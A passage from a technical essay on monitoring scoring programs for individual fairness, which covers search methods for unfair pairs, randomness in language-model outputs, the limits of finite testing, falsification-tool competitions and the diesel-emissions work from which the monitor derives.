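Nghiem et al. and Abbas et al. both report that a guided walk is more consistent than uniform random sampling at finding inputs that violate a requirement. They tested machines, not programs that score people, so the result may not hold for those programs.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares three search methods on 18 neural networks that predict either a person's income or whether a bank's customer will subscribe to a service. Each search looked for the person who got the largest number of clearly different outputs when only protected attributes, such as race and gender, changed. The first method was simulated annealing, with the same kind of exponential acceptance rule as the fairness monitor. The second was a random walk that accepts every step, and the third was a version of annealing that also tries the nearest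 neighbours of the current person. Each search ran for four hours, and the results are averages of ten runs.

Akash and colleagues conclude that annealing did best. It reached the highest count on 94 percent of the networks and was the fastest to find a first discriminatory case on 72 percent. It found the most cases on 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for the random walk, with ties counting for both.

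The detailed results make the advantage look smaller. The random walk reached the same highest count as annealing on 11 of the 18 networks and a slightly higher one on another. Where annealing was ahead, its average lead was never more than one. Annealing's lead in speed also came mostly from networks where every method succeeded within seconds. On the three networks where both annealing and the random walk needed more than a minute, the random walk was faster, but on two of them the times varied so much between runs that the difference means little. On the third, the random walk took 129 seconds on average, against 394 for annealing.

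This is awkward for a monitor with ten seconds per applicant, because it needs help with the hard cases. Still, the comparison did not test the monitor directly. All three methods got starting points from a solver that analyses the inside of the network, which may have left much less for guidance to improve. A count of different outputs also changes only in whole steps, so it can miss small improvements that the fairness score can register. Anyone who builds the monitor should compare it with a plain random walk before spending much effort on β.

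### What fairness testers do differently

Researchers have built many other programs that search for unfair pairs, mostly for developers to use before release. In the usual task, as described in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025), the tester changes a sensitive feature such as gender in a person's data, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the program's decision changes. The tester also alters the other features to reach new cases, and tries to collect as many discriminatory ones as possible.

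The fairness monitor has a narrower task. It holds one real person fixed and looks for the worst comparison, which may involve any feature. A tester can move on to another person if the first is unpromising, but the monitor cannot, because Unica has to decide about this applicant. Testers also have more time. Du and Chen gave each one 10,000 generated samples, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) allowed rival testers an hour when it compared them with exact counting.

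Some testers, called white-box testers, use the program's inner workings. In a neural network, they can compute which small change to an input would alter the output most. This gave them only a modest advantage in one of Du and Chen's experiments, which tested a neural network trained on census data, with gender as the sensitive feature. Between 27 and 33 percent of the samples from three white-box testers were discriminatory, compared with 23 to 27 percent for three black-box testers. These rates are weak evidence of how hard it is to find an unfair pair for one particular applicant, but they suggest that a monitor without access to the program's inner workings could perform nearly as well as one with access.

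The black-box testers offer several ideas for a proposal scheme, and *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) surveys some of them. AEQUITAS searches in two phases to find promising starting cases. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and produces new ones by combining and altering the best. LIMI uses a generative neural network to make the invented people look more natural, which would help an overseer who wants to avoid impossible counterparts.

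Du and Chen add a step to existing testers that uses the training data to find which other feature the sensitive one influences most, such as marital status for age. The step then varies the two together and perturbs the rest. This improved the testers in 93 percent of 1,296 cases. A monitor could also use these relationships between features to decide which ones to change together, but only if the vendor shared the training data or the university had suitable data of its own.

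*MAFT* (2024) imitates the white-box approach by estimating the direction of steepest change from the program's outputs alone, and it limits the number of attempts from each starting case. In the hiring example, a monitor could make such an estimate in five runs by slightly changing the five marks one at a time. The same method would take 427 runs for the 427 features of GRADE, more than twice as many as the program can complete in ten seconds.

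## What an unfair pair proves once it is found

An unfair pair proves the same thing no matter how the monitor found it. Biewer and colleagues state this as a proposition about deterministic programs, which always return the same output for the same input. If FairnessMonitor returns a smallest score below zero for a program P and a set I of actual inputs, then P is not func-fair for I under the contract.

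The proof is short. FairnessMonitor returns the score together with the actual input i₁ and the synthetic input i₂ that produced it, so

f(dIn(i₁, i₂)) − dOut(P(i₁), P(i₂)) < 0.

The distance between the two outputs is therefore larger than f allows. Func-fairness requires this limit to hold between every actual input and every possible input, so the program is not func-fair if even one such pair exceeds it.

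The proof does not depend on β, the proposal scheme or the timeout. A poor search can miss unfair pairs, but any pair it finds is still unfair. Someone who doubts the result can run P on the two inputs and calculate the two distances without repeating the search. For John and Synclair under P′, the last step is 0.126 − 0.18. This shows that P′ is not func-fair for John, or for any group of candidates that includes him.

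### What the proof assumes

The program has to be the same for both inputs. Suppose the university scores an applicant on Monday, the vendor updates the program on Tuesday, and the monitor then compares Monday's score with new scores for synthetic applicants. Any gap could come from the update. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers of language models may change the model offered under a given name without notice, and that some return a fingerprint with each answer to help users track changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) received 48 different fingerprints in 400 calls to one hosted model. A monitor can reduce the risk by scoring the real applicant again at about the same time as the synthetic ones.

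The distances also have to be exact. In the hiring example, L = 6.7 is slightly too low to permit the pair John and Synthia, but rounding hid the violation. In other cases, rounding could show a violation where there is none. To avoid such false reports, a monitor could report a violation only if the score is below zero by more than the largest possible rounding error.

The synthetic input must be one that the program is meant to accept. A careless proposal scheme might subtract 0.3 from John's skill mark of 0.2, producing −0.1. The program might still return a score, but func-fairness does not cover that input. A candidate whose marks are all between 0 and 1 is valid even if it is implausible, so the proposition covers a pair that includes one.

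Finally, the search has to run on the program itself. The Audi search used a model of the car, so the violation it found is only a prediction about the real car.

### Random outputs

Many systems built on language models are not deterministic, because the model draws each word at random. Imagine a program that gives every applicant a score of 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. It treats everyone identically, yet two runs differ by 0.2 half the time, even for the same applicant. A monitor that compared John with himself could report him as half of an unfair pair. (That would at least be a useful warning, since a deterministic program can never fail this comparison.)

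Biewer and colleagues have a separate definition for programs that can return several outputs for the same input. For every output that one input can produce, the other input must be able to produce some output within the limit, and vice versa. The program in the example satisfies this, because everyone can get either score. One observed pair cannot show that a program violates the definition, since the matching output may not have come up. But the definition doesn't depend on how likely each output is, so it would also be satisfied by a program that gives John 0.6 in 99 percent of runs and Synclair 0.4 just as often. Dwork and colleagues' condition, which compares probabilities, could rule out such a program, but a black-box monitor would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

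Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often such a system gives different answers to the same input. They gave a clinical agent, a language-model program that makes a series of decisions about a patient, the same sixteen invented cases ten times each. For six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, two runs on the same case disagreed 8.7 percent of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. For the first model, all the disagreement came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair, and a search for large differences will tend to find the inputs whose outputs vary most.

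How strongly a gap between outputs indicates unfairness depends on how often the system's output changes when the input does not. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested language models that assess the work of call-centre staff. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its judgement in 10.57 percent of cases when the identity details changed, and never when the input stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 changed its judgement in 10.88 percent of cases when the identity details changed, and in 9 percent when the input stayed the same. A single changed judgement is therefore good evidence of unequal treatment by Claude 3.5 Haiku, but very little evidence of it by DeepSeek-R1.

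Setting a language model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not always remove the randomness. At zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped giving different answers to the same input, but a hosted model still did so in 2.3 percent of comparisons. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why this can happen. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit, and a server may add in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, that digit can change which one the model picks.

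Another option is to control the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *Position* (2026) recommends this for fairness tests of generative models, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses the same seed for both sides of every comparison. If fixing the seed makes the program fully deterministic, the proposition holds again, but only for the program with that seed, and a real applicant may get a different one.

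Testing at temperature zero has a similar drawback if the university uses a higher temperature. Suppose that at that higher temperature, one applicant has a 49 percent chance of admission and a similar one has 51 percent. At temperature zero, the program could always reject the first and always admit the second, making a small difference look like a complete reversal.

### Testing the pair again

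Randomness is especially harmful to a monitor that reports the worst of many comparisons. Suppose each comparison has a 0.1 percent chance of showing a false violation. The chance of at least one false violation in m independent comparisons is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵐ, which is 18 percent for 200 comparisons and 95 percent for 3,000. With 200 comparisons per applicant, the monitor would falsely flag about 740 of Unica's 4,096 applicants.

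Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe being misled by a similar effect. They were testing whether AI agents treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage when only the name changes. An early draft compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But the spread of six random numbers from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance could account for nearly all of the apparent disparity.

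The remedy is to treat a pair the search finds as a suspicion and test it again with fresh calls. The retest covers one pair chosen in advance, so the number of earlier trials no longer matters. If every pair were equally noisy, a single retest would show a violation again in only about one in a thousand of the falsely flagged cases, and on average fewer than one of the 740 applicants would remain flagged. The monitor has to rerun both inputs. If it reused the applicant's original score and that score happened to be unusually high, rerunning only the synthetic input could keep confirming a violation that isn't there.

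Some inputs are much noisier than others, so a single repeat may not be enough. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, draw several outputs for each of two inputs and apply a permutation test. The test pools the outputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as the original two. If this rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

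Their test looks for any difference between texts, but a monitor could adapt it to scores and to the limit in the contract. If P′'s scores were partly random, the monitor could score John and Synclair five times each and subtract the allowed 0.126 from each of John's scores. There are 252 ways to split ten scores into two groups of five, and only one puts the five highest in John's group. So if John's advantage were exactly the allowed amount and both candidates' scores varied in the same way, all five of his reduced scores would exceed all five of hers by chance only 0.4 percent of the time. At 50 milliseconds per run, the ten runs would take half a second.

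A monitor that retests several of its lowest-scoring pairs needs a stricter threshold for each one. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With ten pairs, testing each at a threshold of 0.5 percent keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent.

Yes-or-no decisions can need far more runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected rate of disagreement between two inputs is the average rate at which two runs on the same input disagree, plus the square of the difference between the inputs' probabilities of a yes. If one applicant has a 50 percent chance of admission and a similar one has 60 percent, single runs for the two disagree 50 percent of the time, compared with an average of 49 percent for two runs on the same applicant. Comparing how often each applicant gets a yes is more informative,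 but by a standard calculation the monitor would need almost 400 runs per applicant for an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 percent significance level.

### Alexa and Syntbad

Even a violation that survives these checks is only a violation of the contract. Biewer and colleagues use an invented example to illustrate what remains to be worked out. Alexa applies to Unica's university and receives a score low enough for rejection. Her synthetic counterpart, Syntbad, has the same grades and test result, but his university is one place below hers in the official ranking. His score is high enough to keep him in consideration. Unica looks into the two universities and finds that most students at Alexa's are people of colour, which is not true of Syntbad's. The monitor has therefore helped Unica find an unfair score and what Biewer and colleagues call a case of potential racial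 discrimination.

There is a strong case that the scores are unfair. Alexa's university ranks one place above Syntbad's, yet she scored lower. The contract may be wrong to treat neighbours in the ranking as similar, because a single place can separate universities of very different quality, but that difference should favour Alexa. The fairness score does not capture this, because the distances ignore direction. It would have been the same if Alexa had scored higher by the same margin. Syntbad is also a plausible applicant, since he differs from Alexa only in his university.

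The pair does not show which of the two scores is wrong. Alexa's may be too low, Syntbad's may be too high, or both may be wrong. If Syntbad had been the real applicant, the same pair would have counted as a violation for him. Another applicant in the story, Eugene, gets a top score while his counterpart gets an average one, and Unica suspects that the program has overrated Eugene. For Alexa, a few more runs could help. If otherwise identical applicants from universities several places above and below hers all score about as high as Syntbad, her score is the outlier.

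One unfair pair also doesn't show how many other people the problem affects. The search looks for the worst comparison, so it can find an unfair pair even if such pairs are rare. The low score might affect everyone from Alexa's university or only people with exactly her grades. Unica could check this by moving other applicants from that university one place down the ranking and seeing whether their scores rise.

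The evidence for racial discrimination is weaker. The program in the story receives only the university's rank, not information about who studies there. It may have learned from biased past decisions about students from that university, but the dip could also have a cause unrelated to race. If scores jump as much between other neighbouring ranks, the program is erratic in general and has not singled out Alexa's university.

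*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. For each test case, it compares the effect of changing a feature such as a name with the effect of 20 random word substitutions in the same part of the text. It treats the effect as systematic only if the targeted change has a larger effect than the random ones in over 55 percent of cases.

### Unfairness and discrimination

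Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason, citing a 2014 European Court of Justice judgment that uses the same definition. The monitor checks only for different treatment of similar cases and cannot determine whether the difference was justified. They therefore regard unfairness as a useful proxy for discrimination, but a person still has to assess whether discrimination occurred.

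An unfair score does not always lead to an unfair decision. In one example, a program gives an applicant with an excellent CV a lower score because of their age, but the employer knows that the applicant forged a diploma. Rejecting the applicant is fair because of the forgery, even though the score is unfair.

The law may also permit treatment that breaks the contract. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, but it mainly binds EU institutions and member states. Private companies face narrower rules, which cover certain areas, such as employment, and certain characteristics, such as race. They do not generally prohibit treating people differently because of their local origin or financial situation. If a private employer's program gave Alexa a low score because of her home region, the treatment could be legal even though the pair was unfair.

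Biewer and colleagues suggest considering a broader prohibition for AI systems, under which any unequal treatment would need an objective justification. The current rules leave people free to choose whom they deal with, even for irrational reasons, but Biewer and colleagues see no reason to extend this freedom to a program that has merely learned a pattern from data. Their argument is persuasive for patterns that nobody chose, but less so when an employer has deliberately built a preference into the program.

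Conversely, *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) shows that a model can meet a typical fairness criterion, such as performing equally well for each group, and still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones, which may be illegal.

An unfair pair could still matter in court. Someone who claims discrimination normally has to prove the facts behind the claim, which is very hard when a complex program made the assessment. The European Court of Justice has shifted the burden of proof to the other side where a person who appears to have suffered discrimination would otherwise have no effective way to enforce the law. Biewer and colleagues argue that the monitor could supply the initial evidence of discrimination needed for this shift. Alexa would need access to that evidence to use it, but they also suggest limiting applicants'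 access to the results, because applicants could copy details from their synthetic counterparts to get a better score.

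## Why a search that finds nothing does not prove fairness

One unfair pair refutes func-fairness, but confirming func-fairness requires accounting for every pair of an actual input and a possible input, including the pairs the monitor never tried.

### A second program that passes the same search

Suppose the monitor has compared an applicant's data i with several synthetic inputs under a program P, and every fairness score was zero or more. Let u be a possible input that the monitor did not try. Let Q be a second program that gives u an output further from P(i) than f(dIn(i, u)) allows, and gives every other input the same output as P. Q is not func-fair for i, because i and u form an unfair pair.

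Suppose the monitor runs on Q with the same random numbers and the same limit on trials. Each proposal depends only on those random numbers and the outputs so far. The first output is the same as under P, so the first proposal is the same, and so is the second output. This continues until the timeout, so the search never reaches u, and the monitor returns the same score and the same pair for both programs. Any rule that labels P fair based on this result would therefore wrongly label Q fair too.

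This argument holds for any search method and any number of trials, provided that some input is untried and the contract forbids at least one output there. The two programs need to differ very little, as the one-number program from the first section shows. After trials at 75 and 69 percent, the monitor cannot distinguish a program that gives 63 points at 71 percent from one that gives 75, though only the second breaks the contract there.

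It may be reasonable to trust P because nobody would write a program like Q, but that reason comes from knowing how people build programs, not from the search. If a program recognises test inputs and answers them differently, as the software in the diesel scandal did, a failed search is uninformative however long it ran.

### Conditions that compare two runs

A hyperproperty is a condition that relates several runs of a system. Func-fairness is one, since no score is unfair on its own. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) note in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* that standard monitoring techniques cannot handle such conditions.

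*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from confidentiality, where any two runs of a system must agree on when a certain event occurs. Two runs that disagree reveal a violation, but no monitor can establish that the system satisfies the condition, because there may be runs it has not observed. The paper's monitors therefore have three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated and unknown. In these terms, a fairness score below zero means "violated" and any other result means "unknown".

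Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, prove a general version for conditions on all combinations of a system's runs. Unless every conceivable system satisfies such a condition, which would make monitoring pointless, no finite set of observations can establish that a system satisfies it. If some set of runs would break the condition, the system might still produce those runs after the monitor has stopped, and it would then violate the condition however well it had behaved before. Later runs cannot undo a violation. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) uses the term hypersafety for properties whose every violation has finite evidence of this kind. Two runs are always enough to show a violation of func-fairness.

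Chalupa and colleagues also distinguish observed runs from constructed ones, much as the fairness monitor distinguishes actual from synthetic inputs. However, their generators construct whole runs, while the fairness monitor creates only the input and gets the output from the program. In their experiments, constructed runs could make a monitor detect violations much sooner. Constructed runs do not remove the limit, because the result also covers conditions that use them.

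Stucki and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot even detect violations of a condition that requires every run to have a matching partner, because the partner may still turn up in a later run. Biewer and colleagues' definition for programs with random outputs has this form, which is why a single observed pair could not refute it in the previous section.

### Unfairness in a small box

A search is more likely to miss unfairness that is confined to a small region of the input space. Suppose a hiring program gives a score of 0.2 to candidates whose first four marks all lie between 0.55 and 0.60 and whose skill mark lies between 0.25 and 0.30, and gives everyone else 0.7. John has 0.5 in each of the first four marks and 0.2 in skill, so he gets 0.7. The candidates in this box are slightly better than he is in every respect, but they score 0.5 lower. Their input distance from him is between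 0.05 and 0.1, where the illustrative f allows a score difference of at most 0.401, so every one of them forms an unfair pair with John.

The box has a side of 0.05 in each of five marks, so it fills 0.05⁵, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, of the space of candidates. If the monitor draws 3,000 candidates uniformly at random, the chance that at least one falls in the box is 1 − (1 − 3.1 × 10⁻⁷)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.09 percent. The number of marks makes an enormous difference:

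| Number of marks | Share of the space in a box of side 0.05 | Chance of a hit in 3,000 uniform trials | Trials needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 31% | about 5,500 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09% | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00000003% | 7 trillion |

At 50 milliseconds per run, 2.2 million trials would take 31 hours for John alone.

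The fairness score does not help the search find the box. Everyone outside the box gets the same score as John, so the observed distance is zero and the fairness score is f(d), whatever the direction. A candidate whose marks are all 0.04 above John's is just short of the box, but has the same fairness score, 0.161, as a candidate whose marks are all 0.04 below his.

A guided search can do worse than uniform trials here. A search that starts from John and changes one mark at a time must accept at least four moves before a fifth can enter the box. Even the smallest four such moves together raise the fairness score from 0.001 to 0.180. With β at 100, the chance of accepting all four in a row is about one in 59 million, not counting the chance of proposing them.

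A better proposal scheme could find this box. If each trial starts from John and changes every mark by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, 3,000 trials have about a 95 percent chance of hitting the box. But this search would never find a similar box further away, even though the contract restricts scores out to a distance of about 0.35. Programs with such boxes are plausible, since a decision tree splits its inputs into boxes and gives everyone in the same box the same output.

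### Trying every input

The argument with Q fails once every input has been tried. If the hiring program accepts only whole percentages, there are 101⁵ possible candidates, or about 10.5 billion. Trying them all takes about 122 days at one millisecond per run, and almost 17 years at 50 milliseconds. The university or employer would have to do this only once per version of the program, because it could reuse the stored outputs for every later applicant.

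Trying every possible input is feasible for the program in Unica's story because it takes only three pieces of data. With 500 ranked institutions, grade averages from 1.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1, and test results in whole percent, there would be about 1.6 million possible applicants. Testing them all at 50 milliseconds each would take about 22 hours, or about nine days if grade averages had two decimal places. A university with such a program would do better to test every input before the admissions season than to search during it.

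A narrower contract can also reduce the work. If it restricted scores only for candidates within a distance of 0.05 from John, the monitor would have to try roughly 920,000 of the 10.5 billion candidates to check him completely. At one millisecond each, this would take about 15 minutes.

Stucki and colleagues found that finite domains play a similar role in data minimality, a privacy property that forbids a program to collect data it does not need. When a program with this property takes several inputs, a monitor can establish the property only if the set of possible inputs is finite. In practice the set also has to be small. As Abbas and colleagues observe, everything a computer stores comes from a finite set, but a program that takes five marks in ordinary decimal precision has too many possible inputs to check them all.

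Chalupa and colleagues' theorem holds even for finite domains, because it covers systems that may give a different output the next time they receive the same input. A complete table of outputs therefore proves fairness only if the program is deterministic.

There is another way to account for untried inputs, which is to know how fast the program's output can change. Suppose the output distance between any two inputs is at most K times their input distance, and that f changes by at most M per unit of distance. If every possible input i′ lies within a distance δ of some tried input g, and both distances obey the triangle inequality, then

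F(i, i′) ≥ F(i, g) − (K + M) · δ.

The output can change by at most Kδ between g and i′, and the limit can change by at most Mδ. So if every tried input has a fairness score of at least (K + M)δ, no unfair pair exists for i.

The illustrative f doesn't qualify, because it drops suddenly at two points. The simpler f(d) = 0.03 + 2d does, with M equal to 2. Suppose K is 4 and the monitor tries every combination of whole percentages. Every candidate, including those with fractional percentages, is then within 0.005 of one the monitor has tried, so the required margin is 6 × 0.005, or 0.03. If the smallest score is 0.02, the search doesn't show whether the program is fair. Halving the grid spacing would lower the margin to 0.015 but require 31 times as many runs. At one millisecond per run, that would take more than ten years.

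K has to come from the program's design or from a tool that analyses its inner workings. Black-box trials cannot establish it, because the score might always jump at an untried input. No such K exists for a program whose score changes abruptly, such as a decision tree.

### Why convergence theorems do not help before the timeout

Abbas and colleagues proved that the random walk favours low-scoring inputs in the limit, as the number of trials grows without bound. The theorem assumes that the set of inputs is finite and that the proposal scheme can get from any input to any other.

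For the program with the box, with whole-percent candidates, β at 100 and a scheme that is as likely to propose a step as its reverse, the walk would in the long run spend more than 99.9 percent of its time in the box. Yet a search of 3,000 trials that changes one mark at a time will almost certainly never enter it. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens after enough trials, because the timeout comes long before that.

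The number of trials needed depends on the proposal scheme. Abbas and colleagues call the time required "invariably large" and describe it as polynomial in the number of inputs. Even if it were only proportional to that number, the monitor would need billions of trials for the hiring program, enough to try every candidate once. To stop the walk from getting stuck, they keep adjusting β and the proposal scheme so that the search accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. This may well find violations sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular number of trials is enough.

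Eventual success is also a weak reason to recommend a search method, because uniform random trials will eventually hit any box too.

### Violations that some tools miss and others find

Competitions between falsification tools give some idea of how often a search misses a violation that exists. In the yearly ARCH competition (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), each tool looks for inputs that make a simulated machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a pacemaker, break a stated requirement. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers check the reported inputs where their software allows it.

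*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes results for 22 requirements where the tools could largely choose the shape of the input signals. At least one tool found a violation of each requirement, but on nine of them at least one other tool found none in ten runs. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the tools found violations of 20 of the same 22 requirements, and on 11 of those another tool found none in any run.

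ATheNA is the tool most like the fairness monitor, since both use simulated annealing. Its developers also studied each machine and wrote extra guidance for the search by hand, an advantage the monitor lacks. FReaK builds a simplified model of the machine from a few simulations, calculates which input should come closest to a violation, and tries that input on the machine. The table compares both tools with uniform random trials on five of the 2025 requirements.

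| Requirement | Successful runs out of ten: uniform random | ATheNA | FReaK | FReaK's average number of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.8 |
| A car that shifts into first gear stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 1 | 4 | 10 | 8.7 |
| A car that shifts into fourth gear stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 3 | 0 | 10 | 2.4 |
| The last two of five cars regularly keep a gap of at least 8 for 5 seconds | 0 | 1 | 10 | 176.7 |
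| All gaps between five cars stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds | 7 | 10 | 10 | 110.5 |

On the first requirement, a user of ATheNA could have run up to 15,000 simulations without finding a violation that FReaK found in about five. The choice of method matters even within one tool. Ψ-TaLiRo failed on this requirement in all ten runs with one search method, and succeeded in all ten with another after an average of 35 simulations. (The first method was at a disadvantage, as it had to share its 1,500 simulations among ten requirements.)

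Repeating a search helps only if each run has a reasonable chance of success. A third tool, ForeSee, broke the speed requirement in five of its ten runs. If its true success rate is one half, ten independent runs would all fail only about one time in a thousand. But a method that almost never reaches the right region would probably fail in all ten runs, and might well fail in a hundred. This is a reason for caution about the second Audi, on which Biewer and colleagues ran their search 100 times without finding a violation.

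In 2026 a new tool called GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, violated the speed requirement in its first simulation in all ten runs. It used signals of a fixed shape, for which ATheNA and uniform random trials again failed every time. GPT-5 was given the names of the signals, so it could presumably infer that it should open the throttle and leave the brake alone. A fairness contract gives no comparable hint about where to search.

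Perhaps the best warning comes from the two requirements that nobody broke in the 2026 comparison, one on the pressure in a steam condenser and the other on the position of a magnet that a neural network controls. FReaK had broken both in all ten runs the year before, after an average of 45 and 192 simulations, and the organisers had confirmed its results. The machines and requirements were the same in 2026, but FReaK did not take part. The 2026 results still contained a warning about the magnet, because three tools broke its requirement in all ten runs with signals of a fixed shape. But nobody broke the condenser's requirement with either kind of signal, so someone who read only the new results might have concluded that the condenser always meets it.

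These figures don't measure how often a fairness monitor would miss an unfair pair, because the organisers want requirements that are hard to break, the tools ran with different settings, and a scoring program differs from a car. An ordinary fairness check also has no rival tool to find what the search missed. The same problem arises once in the competition, with SB2, an artificial model that the organisers added in 2025. No tool in either year broke its requirement, so the results cannot show whether SB2 contains a violation.

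## What the smallest score says when no violation is found

A search that finds no violation still returns the smallest fairness score it computed. Biewer and colleagues consider this score useful because, even without a violation, "we still learn how robustly [the applicants] are treated fairly". The idea comes from their work on diesel cars, where a similar score measures how far a car is from breaking a contract about its emissions.

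### Robust cleanness

In 2014 and 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that could distinguish official emissions tests from ordinary driving. The cars met the legal limits during the test, but on the road the software prioritized other goals over clean exhaust. Other manufacturers had done the same, and Biewer writes that the scandal led to the recall of millions of cars.

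The test was easy to recognise because it was always the same. Under the EU rules of the time, a car had to follow the New European Driving Cycle, which fixes its speed for each of 1,180 seconds, on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Barthe and colleagues note that Volkswagen's software worked as expected only in or very close to these laboratory conditions. The software would therefore count as clean under a definition that covers only the standard test.

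Robust cleanness makes the first section's looser definition of clean software precise, and it also covers drives that resemble the test. Its contract sets two thresholds, κi for inputs and κo for outputs. As long as the car's speed stays within κi of the standard drive, its emissions must stay within κo of those on the standard drive. For example, Biewer would count it as a violation if a car emitted 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the test but 240 when someone drove the same cycle 5 km/h slower throughout.

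Func-fairness comes from a generalisation of this condition that replaces the two thresholds with a function f. For a car with a single emissions figure at the end of the drive, robust cleanness is the special case where f equals κo for every drive within κi of the standard one and sets no limit for other drives. The parts of the two analyses match as follows.

| Diesel car | Scoring program |
|---|---|
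| Standard test drive | Actual input |
| Another drive | Synthetic input |
| Nitrogen oxides emitted per kilometre | Score |
| Largest difference in speed at any second | Input distance |
| Difference in emissions | Output distance |
| κo, for drives within κi | f(input distance) |
| κo minus the observed difference in emissions | Fairness score |

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, checked a Nissan NV200 in this way on a dynamometer. They chose thresholds of 15 km/h and 180 mg/km. On the standard cycle, the car emitted 180 mg/km. On a second cycle with harder acceleration, it emitted 204 mg/km, well within the contract. On a third cycle, the target speed swung by up to 5 km/h around the standard speed, and the car emitted 584 mg/km. This is 404 mg/km more than on the standard cycle, so the car broke the contract.

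They had designed these cycles themselves. The later work on falsification was meant to find such cycles automatically.

### Two Audis

Biewer and colleagues ran the search described earlier on a predictor of a car's emissions. They first recorded six trips on public roads in two Audi A6 diesels, one from 2020 and its successor from 2021, which they call A20 and A21. An app read each car's speed, acceleration and nitrogen oxide emissions once per second. To predict the emissions at a given speed and acceleration, the predictor averages all the emissions values recorded within 2 km/h of that speed and 2 m/s² of that acceleration.

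They kept the input threshold of 15 km/h. For the output threshold, they subtracted the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km from each car's legal limit for road tests. This gave 168 − 80 = 88 mg/km for A20 and 120 − 80 = 40 mg/km for A21, which had to meet a stricter road limit. Each run of the search stopped after 3,000 trials if it had found no violation.

| Milligrams per kilometre | A20 | A21 |
|---|---|---|
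| Predicted emissions on the standard drive | 86 | 9 |
| Predicted emissions on the drive with the smallest score | 182 | 11 |
| Observed difference | 96 | 2 |
| Allowed difference | 88 | 40 |
| Smallest score | −8 | 38 |

The violation for A20 is the one described earlier. For A21, the smallest score in 100 runs was 40 − |9 − 11| = 38. (Both the preprint and the journal article give 84 instead of 86 when they add up the upper limit for A20, but only 86 fits the score of −8. The limit should therefore be 174 mg/km, not 172.)

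The output distance does not depend on direction, so a drive with unusually low emissions also lowers the score. Such a drive could not break either contract, though, because emissions could fall below those of the standard drive by at most 86 for A20 and 9 for A21.

The two scores depend heavily on the thresholds. With an allowed difference of 100 for A20, the same drive would have scored 4 and the search would have continued. The observed differences are easier to compare. A drive close to the standard one more than doubled A20's predicted emissions, while no drive the search tried changed A21's by more than about 2 mg/km.

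### What the predictor leaves out

These results concern the predictor, and the cars might behave differently for several reasons. For example, the predictor uses only the speed and acceleration at each moment, so it cannot represent software that reacts to engine temperature or the time since the engine started.

The predictor also averages over a wide range of accelerations. The harder acceleration in the Nissan test was 1.5 m/s², compared with 0.94 in the standard cycle. For 0.94, the predictor would average everything recorded between −1.06 and 2.94, and for 1.5, everything between −0.5 and 3.5. Most of the data would be the same, so it could easily miss a sharp rise in emissions between the two.

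A more basic problem is that all the recordings come from the road. Suppose a car cleans its exhaust properly only when it detects the laboratory test, as Volkswagen's did. The predictor has no laboratory recordings to learn from, so it predicts road emissions for the standard drive too, and its predictions don't show the difference between the two kinds of driving. The search could therefore find no violation in such a car.

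Biewer also left one of the four A21 trips out of the predictor because its emissions were significantly higher than in the other three. The car was cleaning its particulate filter and nitrogen oxide adsorber during that trip, though he was not certain that this explained the difference. Leaving the trip out may be reasonable, but a predictor that included it could have given a different smallest score.

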